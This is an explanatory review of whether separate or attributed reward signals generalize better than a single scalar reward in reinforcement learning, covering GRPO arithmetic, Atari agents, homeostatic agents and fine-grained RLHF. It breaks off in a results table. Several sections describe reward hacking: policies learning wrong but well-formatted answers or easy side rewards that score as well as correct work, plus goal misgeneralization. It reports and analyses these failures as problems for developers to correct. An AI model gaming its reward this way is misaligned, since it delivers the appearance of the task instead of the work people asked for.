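# Does separate, attributed feedback generalize better than a single scalar reward?

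## What it means to keep feedback separate

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, an evaluator rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs like the highly rated ones become more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reinforcement learning after a first stage in which the model learns to predict text. The algorithm usually receives one number per output, called a scalar reward, even when that number combines several judgments. For example, one program may mark the answer right or wrong, another may check the layout, and a group of people may choose between two replies.

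Some researchers have tried to keep those judgments apart. They give the algorithm a list of scores (a vector reward), record who or what produced each judgment, or have evaluators write out what is wrong. They hope the resulting model will behave better in situations its training did not cover and will less often get a high score without doing the job. Their experiments differ considerably in what they change. Part of the question can be answered without experiments, from the arithmetic of the standard training method.

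### From a rating to a change in the model

A policy is the model in training, seen as a rule $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that gives a probability to each possible output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the language-model case is simpler than classical reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. Here the model usually answers once and receives one reward for the whole answer, and the next prompt comes from a dataset. Training looks for the parameters that maximize the expected reward,

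$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

often with a penalty for drifting far from the model that training started from.

For a school arithmetic problem a program can supply $r$ by checking the answer. No program can check helpfulness, so developers train a reward model: a second model that predicts evaluators' judgments and scores outputs during training. The usual recipe shows people two responses to a prompt and records which one they prefer. It then fits scores so that

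$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal scores, and has about an 88% chance of preferring a response that scores two points higher. The record shows only which response the person chose, not whether they chose it because it was accurate, polite, or short.

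Once outputs have rewards, the policy gradient turns them into a change of parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The algorithm samples some outputs and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Raw rewards make this noisy, so most methods first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. The result is called the advantage, which is positive for outputs with rewards above the baseline and negative for those below it.

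Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline by sampling a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths problem and only answer A is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives A an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5 each. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division because a small standard deviation inflates the influence of prompts on which nearly all answers are right or wrong.

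### What a sum loses

Suppose a model receives one reward for a correct answer, a second for following the required format, and a third for staying within a length limit. The common practice is to aggregate these rewards by giving each a fixed weight and adding them up: $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the information lost in this step. Under equal weights, the reward vectors [1,0,0] and [0,1,0] have the same sum, although the first belongs to a correct answer in the wrong format and the second to a wrong answer in the right format.

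We can see how this affects training by returning to the four answers and ignoring length. Suppose A is correct but badly formatted, B and C are wrong but well formatted, and D is wrong and badly formatted. Their summed rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO gives A, B and C an advantage of 0.5 each, so the update reinforces the two wrong answers as strongly as the correct one.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of information in every kind of evaluator. It treats evaluation as lossy compression that maps different behaviours to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. On that view, summing the separate scores is only the last of several steps that lose information. It is also the easiest to undo, since the separate scores already exist.

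### Why separation alone changes nothing

Undoing it does not help by itself. Write $J_k$ for the expected value of component $k$ alone. With fixed weights,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k w_k r_k\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\Big] = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta J_k .$$

The gradient of the summed reward is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. A developer who computes one gradient per reward and then adds them with the same weights has done more work to arrive at the same update. Subtracting averages makes no difference either, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For Dr. GRPO the equality therefore holds in every single group of outputs, as the four answers show:

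| Answer | Correct | Format | Sum | Sum minus its mean | Each minus its own mean, then added | Each fully normalized, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 1.50 − 0.87 = 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 + 0.50 = 0.25 | −0.50 + 0.87 = 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 + 0.50 = 0.25 | −0.50 + 0.87 = 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 − 0.50 = −0.75 | −0.50 − 0.87 = −1.37 |

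The fifth and sixth columns agree on every line, and the right answer still ties with the two wrong ones. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) concludes more generally that a problem with a weighted linear combination of rewards is always equivalent to a problem with one reward, so the combination gains nothing over a single reward. Researchers also dispute whether a scalar can express every goal, but the equivalence holds either way.

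The identity also does not show that the sum is a good target. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model of training that adds, with equal weight, a hard reward for the main task and an easier reward for something else. Even the exact policy gradient, which follows the sum without any normalization, ends at the behaviour that earns the easy reward, as do GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

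### Where separation can still matter

The identity holds when the scores already exist, their weights are fixed, they are combined by a plain sum, none is rescaled separately, and the reward does nothing except multiply the update. Any of these conditions can fail, and if an experiment shows a benefit from separate feedback, it should be possible to identify which one failed.

The reward model is the earliest point at which feedback can be kept separate. When people judge only which of two responses is better overall, their reasons are lost before policy training starts. Fitting one model to overall choices is a different statistical problem from fitting separate models to accuracy, tone and length and adding their predictions. The two procedures can disagree, especially on outputs unlike those the evaluators saw.

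Some algorithms also train a value network to predict how much reward is still to come, and use the prediction as the baseline. A network that predicts each reward separately might learn faster than one that predicts only the total. Lambert shows that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if it does not depend on the chosen output. Any benefit must therefore come from less noise, or from methods that use predictions in place of part of the actual reward. Much recent work on language models uses GRPO, which has no value network and so cannot benefit in this way.

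Recent methods exploit the normalization condition most. Dividing a summed reward by its standard deviation rescales the whole update for that prompt without balancing the components. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's advantage leans toward whichever reward has the highest variance. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which also deals with reward combinations that become indistinguishable during training, used a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. In such a sum, the score with the wider range can easily dominate. Both methods normalize each reward within the group before adding, which amounts to replacing each weight $w_k$ with $w_k/s_k$, where $s_k$ is that reward's standard deviation in the group. In the last column of the table, A now leads B and C because only one answer in four was correct while two were well formatted. If those counts were swapped, the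 same procedure would favour format. Separate normalization therefore changes the weights, but not necessarily in the direction the developer wants.

A developer can deliberately build the priority into a nonlinear aggregation rule. Liu and colleagues discuss a rule that grants one reward only if another reaches a threshold. If the format point counts only for correct answers, the four scores become 1, 0, 0, 0, which removes the tie. The developer needs the separate scores to compute this reward, but the optimizer still receives only a single number.

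Clipping is a less obvious nonlinearity. GRPO and its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, often take several steps on one batch of outputs. Clipping stops the push on an output's probability once it has moved past a set limit in the direction given by its advantage. Suppose an output has an advantage of +1 on one reward and −1 on another, and its probability has already risen past the limit. If the algorithm sums the advantages first, they cancel and there is no push in either direction. If it clips each reward separately, the upward push stops while the downward push continues. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that clips first and weights afterwards. The paper reports that weighting first cuts the total size of the advantages by 60–65% in simulated control tasks, and it treats the cut as lost signal.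 The identity gives some reason for caution about that interpretation, because a weighted sum should be small when two objectives pull in opposite directions. The figure therefore measures how often the objectives conflict and does not by itself establish that the update was wrong.

Developers can also combine feedback one stage later, at the gradients. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes a full gradient for each of two rewards and compares their directions. If the gradients roughly agree, the method partly evens out their lengths before adding them, so that the larger does not dominate. With the mixing parameter at zero, it simply adds them. If the gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, unless one objective has priority, in which case it changes only the lower-priority gradient.

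The weights can also change during training. Yuan and colleagues recompute them at intervals, raising the weight of whichever reward is lagging, unstable or stagnant. The identity still holds at any one step, but the target changes over time, and changing it requires having kept the separate scores.

Developers may merge feedback over time as well as across criteria, for example by adding up the scores of every turn in a long conversation before training. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents for dementia care, argues that the policy then cannot distinguish helpful turns from harmful ones.

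Finally, a developer can put feedback in the prompt for the model to read. In everything above, a reward multiplies an update. With a criticism $c$ in the prompt, the policy becomes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$, a different function that also takes the criticism as input, and the identity no longer applies.

### Scores, labels and words

"Separate, attributed feedback" covers three changes to a scalar reward that researchers can make independently. With a scalar reward, Answer A gets 1 out of 2. With separate scores, it gets 1 for correctness and 0 for format. A source label records which evaluator, criterion or instruction produced a judgment, for example that the answer-checking program or a particular physician gave the 1. A critique puts the judgment in words, for example that the result is right but should have been on its own line, as instructed.

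None of these implies the others. A single overall score can carry the name of the person who gave it, while a critique can be anonymous and mix five complaints in one sentence. A vector reward has a fixed place for each criterion, which works as a label for the training code. The policy and the reward model are not given that label unless a developer feeds it to them, and it does not identify the person who made the judgment.

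Rubrics often cause confusion because they can still produce a scalar reward. A rubric is a checklist of written criteria that a judge model uses to score an output. If the judge's marks are combined in a weighted sum, the policy trains on a single number, and the rubric changes only how the evaluator reaches it. An experiment that replaces an overall rating with a rubric and reports a better model has tested the quality of the evaluation at least as much as the separation of its parts.

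### What "generalizes better" can mean

One meaning involves held-out criteria, which are standards that played no part in the training reward. For example, a developer might reward correctness and brevity, then ask independent judges whether a reader can follow the explanation. This meaning comes closest to the worry behind the question, that a model learns what its evaluators measure and neglects the rest. Tests of this kind are uncommon. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, test their maths models on three outside problem sets but score them on accuracy, format and length, the same criteria they rewarded.

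Generalization can also mean performing well in new circumstances, such as new prompts, rules or environments. Lambert describes a strong test of this by Chu and colleagues, in which models learned to navigate city streets using absolute directions (north, east) and then had to use relative ones (left, right). Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on worked examples lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. The comparison doesn't involve separate rewards, but it shows that a training method can have a large effect under changed conditions that testing on the original task would not have revealed.

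Fang and colleagues ran a milder test that does bear on separation. They trained for helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts from one collection, Alpaca, and evaluated on that collection and two others. Compared with GRPO on the combined reward, their method gained 0.71 points in usefulness and 0.85 in harmlessness on Alpaca, 0.57 and 0.60 on the second collection, and 0.16 and 0.03 on the third. The benefit carried over to the two collections not used for training, but it was smaller there. The GRPO model already scored higher on the third collection, so there may have been less room to improve.

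The last meaning is resistance to over-optimization. Training maximizes a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people want, and over-optimization is the stage at which the proxy still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimization, the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is wrong. To detect this, researchers track a second measure of quality throughout training, often plotted against the distance from the starting model. In one experiment that Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and fitted two reward models, one to train on and one only to test with. After about 150,000 training samples, improvement on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This kind of test catches quirks of a single reward model but misses any bias that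 the evaluators brought to both halves of the data, which is a reason to prefer human judgment or held-out criteria as the second measure.

### Reward hacking and misgeneralization

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that damage it. Li and colleagues use a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is open to hacking if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Wrong but tidy answers that outscore correct ones are an example of this, caused by a fault in the scoring.

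Misgeneralization can happen even with perfect scoring. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trains on a video game in which the coin it must reach is always at the end of the level. The agent receives a reward only for getting the coin, as the designers intend, but it learns to head for the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure more precisely, as behaviour in a new situation that fits some other goal even though the system is still capable of the intended one.

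Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization need different remedies, although Wang and colleagues list the second among the synonyms and near relations of the first. A developer can tell them apart by asking what score the training reward would have given the bad behaviour. If the score is high, the behaviour is reward hacking, and the developer has to repair the reward. A low score means misgeneralization, where the reward was fine but training never included the situation that would have exposed the error. The two can occur together when an imperfect goal also generalizes badly, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

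Splitting the reward helps more with hacking than with the coin game. When a model hacks its reward, separate scores at least let a developer notice that the format score is rising while the correctness score falls, and change the rule. If the coin game's designers had kept one score for touching the coin and another for reaching the end of the level, the two would have matched in every training level, so the pair would have held no more information than either score alone. A written instruction or critique that mentions the coin does contain the missing distinction, and a label showing which score the designers cared about might too. Only an experiment can establish whether a model learns anything from that distinction.

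## Simulated agents with one value estimate per reward

Researchers gave separate rewards to game-playing agents years before they tried the idea on language models. These agents learn to estimate how much reward is still to come. Researchers had them make a separate estimate for each reward, such as one for the points from fruit and another for the danger from ghosts, and combined the estimates to choose each action. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used networks that are tiny by today's standards. But one comes close to an ideal comparison, because it trained the same network with and without separate rewards.

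### One value function for each reward

Q-learning, a standard method for such agents, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate toward a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Training one estimate on another like this is called bootstrapping. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that supplies the estimates.

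van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward by source into $r = \sum_k r_k$ and gave each part its own estimate $Q_k$. Their method, HRA, minimizes the sum of the separate errors,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(r_k + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a';\theta^-) - Q_k(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\theta^-$ is a slightly older copy of the network's parameters. In its basic form, the agent then takes the action with the highest sum $\sum_k Q_k(s,a)$.

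DQN would train the same network only on the error in the total. Suppose the network overestimates the value of fruit A by 1 and underestimates the value of fruit B by 1. The two errors cancel in the total, so DQN does not correct them, but its prediction will be wrong when the agent finds A without B. The hybrid loss penalizes both errors from the start.

Each part may also depend on much less information than the whole. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent collecting $n$ fruits on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent and fruits can be arranged in $10^{2n+2}$ ways. An estimate for one fruit needs only the positions of the agent and that fruit, which have $10^4$ combinations, so $n$ small problems replace one that grows exponentially. Finding the shortest route through all the fruits is also a form of the travelling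 salesman problem, and a compact formula for its exact solution is unlikely to exist. The researchers therefore aimed for a reasonable route that an agent could learn quickly, without guaranteeing the best one.

### Fruit collection and Ms. Pac-Man

The toy task for HRA uses a grid of this size with ten possible fruit locations, five of them filled at random in each episode. The agent earns +1 per fruit, and an episode ends when it has eaten all five or after 300 steps. HRA and DQN used the same network, with a hidden layer of 250 units followed by ten groups of outputs, one per location. HRA, which learned from each group separately, performed clearly better than DQN, which learned from their sum.

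Van Seijen and colleagues also tried two kinds of target with each method: the usual value of the best future behaviour, and the value of moving at random from the next step on, which still indicates roughly where the fruit is. HRA did best with the random-movement target and DQN with the usual one. When every part value is based on the same future behaviour, the part values add up exactly to the value of the total reward, just as separate gradients add up to the gradient of a sum. HRA and DQN therefore had the same function to learn under the random-movement target, and HRA beat even DQN's better version. The gain must have come from how easily the network learned the function, which is a stronger conclusion than the paper draws. One reservation is that the researchers tuned the discount factor and step size separately for each method.

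Other versions of HRA added knowledge of the game, and each addition brought a further large improvement:

- The estimate for each location saw only the agent's position and whether that location held a fruit.
- The algorithm also knew which states could yield no further reward for a given part. This gave a big boost because the problem became simple enough for an exact lookup table in place of the hidden layer.
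- The agent also learned how to reach all ten locations, including those that were empty at the time.

DQN got worse when the researchers restricted its network in the first of these ways. On this task, splitting the reward helped without extra knowledge, and it also let the agent use knowledge that did not help DQN.

The same two influences are much harder to separate in Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The researchers extracted the position of every object from the screen and added a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a ghost. As the agent explored the four mazes, it built close to 1,800 lookup tables, each estimating how easily it could reach one location. It then multiplied each estimate by the value of whatever object was there. As a baseline, the researchers trained A3C, a standard single-reward method, for 800 million frames,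 while HRA trained for about 150 million.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, screen pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier program on each test | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The random-start test is more relevant to generalization because it starts the agent from positions taken from a human's game. HRA kept 94% of its fixed-start score, while the dueling network, which had the best earlier random-start score, kept only 36%. However, an agent with a table for every location it can reach in a maze should cope well with a new starting point, whether or not its reward is split.

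The A3C results show that object positions alone do not explain HRA's score. Van Seijen and colleagues did not test a single-reward agent with the same maps, ghost penalty and exploration methods, so it is unknown how much the split contributed. The way they combined the estimates also mattered. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then declined, because the ghost estimates outweighed everything else when few pellets remained, and the agent could not finish levels. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the point-earning estimates to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. In a final experiment, the agent reached the game's maximum of 999,990 points by memorizing successful sequences of actions, a technique that the researchers acknowledge does not generalize.

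Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) later ran a comparison without the map knowledge, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*. They divided the points by source in six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man. In Gopher, for instance, killing a monster earns 80 points and filling a hole earns 20. They started from MMDQN, a single-reward method that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, and extended it to predict the separate returns jointly. The extended method matched or beat HRA on all six games, but on several it did not beat MMDQN, which was trained only on the total. The comparison is small, with three training runs per method, but it tests separation more directly than the Ms. Pac-Man scores above. It gives little sign that separate rewards help a strong single-reward learner on ordinary Atari games.

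### Agents with several bodily needs

An animal's needs don't add up to a single score the way points in a game do, since no amount of water makes up for a lack of food. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) simulates this problem. Its agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and has four internal variables, one for each resource. Every variable starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and falls by 0.004 per step unless the agent is near the matching resource. If the agent stays near one resource, the other three variables keep falling.

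The single-reward agent was one DQN, rewarded for reducing its combined distance from the four targets. The modular agent had one smaller DQN for each variable and chose the action with the highest sum of the four value estimates. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total. Each module saw the same surroundings and internal variables as the single network but received a different reward. The researchers tuned the discount factor for the single-reward agent and used that value for both. Each agent learned during one continuous run of 30,000 steps.

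The clearest difference was in exploration. Q-learning agents usually start by acting at random, then do so less and less. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single-reward agent improved with longer phases, while the modular agent did about equally well with any length. With only one step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single-reward agents. The researchers suggest that actions driven by one module also provide exploration for the others. For example, when the need for water takes the agent across the grid, the food module can learn about places that its own value estimates would not have led the agent to visit.

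The modular agent also settled near its targets sooner than the single-reward agent, which overshot them at first. Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed the fourth variable at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. In 50 runs of each kind, the modular agent generally kept its other three variables steady, while the single-reward agent's variables drifted from their targets without a clear recovery.

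The two agents also had different reward formulas, which weakens this result as evidence that separate rewards generalize better. Write $d_i$ for the distance of variable $i$ from its target. The single agent was rewarded for reducing $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^4}$, and each module was rewarded for reducing its own $d_i^2$. Once the fourth variable is stuck 15 units from its target, it dominates the square root. If the agent then corrects another variable that is one unit off, with the other two on target, the module for that variable earns 1, while the single-reward agent earns $\sqrt{15^4+1}-15^2$, or about 0.002. The change therefore removed nearly all of the single agent's incentive to look after its other needs, which could explain much of its failure to recover. A fairer control would be a single DQN that receives the sum of the four module rewards. The difference in formulas is less of a concern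 for the exploration and speed results, because when the four distances are equal, as they are at the start, a small correction earns a module only about twice what it earns the single agent.

A later journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to more environments and more needs. It reports that modular agents coped well as needs were added and as the environment changed, which it attributes to their built-in exploration and more efficient representations. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a single, non-modular learner that also regulated itself in a problem with two resources. The work aimed to imitate one autonomous animal, so it does not settle which design learns better.

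### When the parts plan different futures

In the basic form of HRA, each estimate assumes that from the next step on, the agent will act optimally for that estimate's own part of the reward. These assumptions can conflict because the agent can only take one action at a time. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) recounts that Russell and Zimdars used a counterexample in 2003 to show that combining separate Q-learners can produce a poor overall policy. Laroche and colleagues later analyzed the problem as the "attractor phenomenon."

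For example, suppose an agent is on a square with fruit on three neighbouring squares. It can move or wait, each fruit is worth 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent waits, each fruit's value is estimated as if the agent will go straight to that fruit on the next step, so each estimate is 0.9 and the total is 2.7. If the agent takes one fruit now, it gets 1, but the other two are then two steps away and contribute 0.81 each, for a total of 2.62. Waiting has the higher total, so the agent waits. Its situation is then unchanged, so it waits again and never eats. The same happens for any discount factor above 0.5.

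The random-movement target avoids the contradiction, since all the parts assume the same future, although that future is a poor guide in some tasks. The more general solution is to make every part bootstrap on the action that the whole agent would choose:

$$y_k = r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s',a).$$

Russell and Zimdars used an update of this kind, and so did Fatemi and Tavakoli. Zhang and colleagues prove that their version brings the expected total to the optimal value when it is applied exactly and repeatedly. In the fruit example, taking a fruit is worth $1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47$, because reaching each of the other fruits takes two more steps. Waiting first is worth nine tenths of that, so the agent takes a fruit right away.

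With this correction, the targets $y_k$ add up to $r + \gamma \max_a \sum_j Q_j(s',a)$, which is exactly the target of an ordinary single-reward learner. The agent is again looking for the same policy as DQN, so any remaining benefit has to come from easier learning. But learning is also harder than in HRA. The estimate for fruit A now depends on the other fruits, because they affect the agent's route and therefore when it reaches A. The main reason for expecting each part to be easy to learn was that it could ignore everything except two positions, which is no longer true.

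Another drawback, according to Fatemi and Tavakoli, is that the separate estimates make sense only when added together. This seems too strong for a plain sum of rewards. Once the agent's overall policy stops changing, each part learns how much of its own reward that policy will collect. It no longer represents how much the agent could collect by pursuing that reward alone.

### Whether one number is enough

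The experiments above concern how quickly and reliably an agent learns, but researchers have also disagreed about whether a single reward could ever be enough, however well the agent learned from it. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize a scalar reward. They argued that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treated learning with multiple objectives as a special case whose solutions would not usually apply to the general problem.

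Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the scalar is the special case, a vector with one entry. Their main technical objection is that a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4 and one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, so no weights can express a user's preference for some of each. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. A weighted sum cannot guarantee this, because a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a small enough loss of safety, however heavily safety is weighted.

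The objection is strong against fixed weights but weaker against scalar rewards in general. A developer who knows the trade-off can apply any rule to the separate totals at the end of a run and give the agent the result as its reward. If the reward is the lower of the two totals, the three policies score 0, 4 and 0, so the balanced one is best. A single number can also give safety strict priority over speed if safety changes only in whole steps and speed has a limited range, because a large enough weight on safety then prevents any gain in speed from outweighing a loss of safety. The agent may learn slowly from a reward that arrives only at the end, but that reward still expresses the intended trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues also cite animals as evidence, since food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. A single reward can account for this too if it depends on the agent's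 internal state. Dulberg and colleagues' single-reward agent kept its four variables close to a range of different targets before the disturbance they introduced.

This reply assumes that the trade-off is fixed. If priorities change, an agent trained only on the total has no record of the separate rewards. Vamplew and colleagues favour agents that learn policies for many possible priorities in advance, which they argue can switch almost immediately. They count this as generalization to new tasks and cite earlier work on changing weights to support it, but their paper contains no experiment. They also see a safety benefit, because an overseer who disliked an outcome could select a different trade-off without retraining the agent.

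The argument about changing priorities is the stronger of the two, but separate estimates alone don't secure the benefit. In HRA's basic form, a developer can change the weights and add up the same estimates again, since each describes the best pursuit of one reward. The new sum can still lead the agent into the kind of trap described above. Estimates that bootstrap on the joint action avoid the trap, but they reflect behavior under the old weights and need further training when the weights change. To switch at once, an agent needs policies or estimates prepared for the new weights, which splitting the reward doesn't provide by itself. A developer with a single-reward agent can also log the reward components, recompute the total under the new priorities and retrain.

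New weights also help only if the goal in question was among the rewards and the agent could tell it apart from the others. The experiments with HRA and the homeostatic agents used random starting positions and a clamped variable, which show whether an agent still performs well under changed conditions but do not test for goal misgeneralization. To test for that, researchers would have to train an agent on several rewards that usually coincide, then make them conflict and see which one it follows. If the rewards always coincided during training, as in the coin game, their value functions would be identical and new weights could not help.

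## Separate rewards for separate writing errors

A game designer knows which event earned which points, but in a written answer someone has to mark each error and where it occurs. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to do this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, and trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), also gives rewards partway through an answer, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes produced its results.

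### Scoring an answer piece by piece

The main task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. Annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and facts that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted missing information. Two annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed in 83% of cases on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant or repetitive, in 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and in 85% on whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance for each part of a sentence (split at commas and semicolons), factuality for each sentence, and completeness for the whole answer.

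The relevance and factuality models give +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. The completeness model gives a score on a continuous scale. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ is 1 at the segment's last token and 0 everywhere else, so each score is added only at the end of its segment. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

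One example in the paper is an answer about the three most common gases in the atmosphere. It opens with an irrelevant sentence about gravity, correctly names nitrogen and oxygen, and then names carbon dioxide instead of argon. The table uses the weights from the main experiment (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality, 0.3 for completeness) and assumes that the reward models agree with the annotator and that the completeness score is −1.

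| Segment | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on gravity | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.2 |
| "The most common gas," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| "by dry air volume," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| "is nitrogen." | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Sentence on oxygen | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Sentence on carbon dioxide | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

A conventional reward model would give one number at the end, and the algorithm would need many answers to isolate the carbon dioxide claim as the problem. Here the false sentence itself receives the negative reward. The total is still +1.9, however, because the formula allows true statements to offset false ones.

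### The same reward, paid more often

Wu and colleagues first tested their method on toxicity, which they treated as a single kind of error. They trained GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, to continue prompts from a collection of 100,000 that tend to elicit offensive text. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gives a text $y$ a score $T(y)$ between 0 and 1. One version of the model received $1-T(y)$ at the end of each output. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the fall in the score that the sentence caused:

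$$T(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - T(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

Adding up these rewards cancels all the intermediate scores and leaves the score of the empty output minus $T(y)$. The two versions therefore had the same total reward, apart from a constant, and differed only in when it arrived, so the experiment isolates the effect of reward frequency.

The researchers sampled four outputs per test prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score. It averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per output, and 0.081 after training with one per sentence. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, was 9.58 before training, 11.75 with one reward per output, and 9.77 with one per sentence. Training with sentence rewards thus produced less toxic and more fluent text than training with a single reward. But the detector that supplied the reward also measured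 toxicity, so only perplexity is independent of the training reward. The researchers also tuned the two versions separately, and the penalty they chose for drifting from the original model was three times as heavy for the single reward.

Timing matters partly because of how the training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, assigns credit. It credits each token with later rewards that its value network did not predict, discounted by a fixed factor for every token in between. With the factor of 0.95 used for the sentence rewards, an unexpected reward 50 tokens later counts for at most 8% of its size. The single-reward version used 0.99, which keeps up to 61% but also adds more noise from the rest of the output.

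### Three error types in long answers

For question answering, Wu and colleagues used 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. They fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then had workers mark errors in its answers to the remaining training questions. The same workers also compared pairs of answers to provide data for a conventional reward model. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question, while writing a full answer took about 15.

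The table shows how the three error-specific reward models scored the trained models on the test questions. The researchers also retrained their own model with a higher and a lower weight on relevance.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 written answers | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| All written answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Single preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
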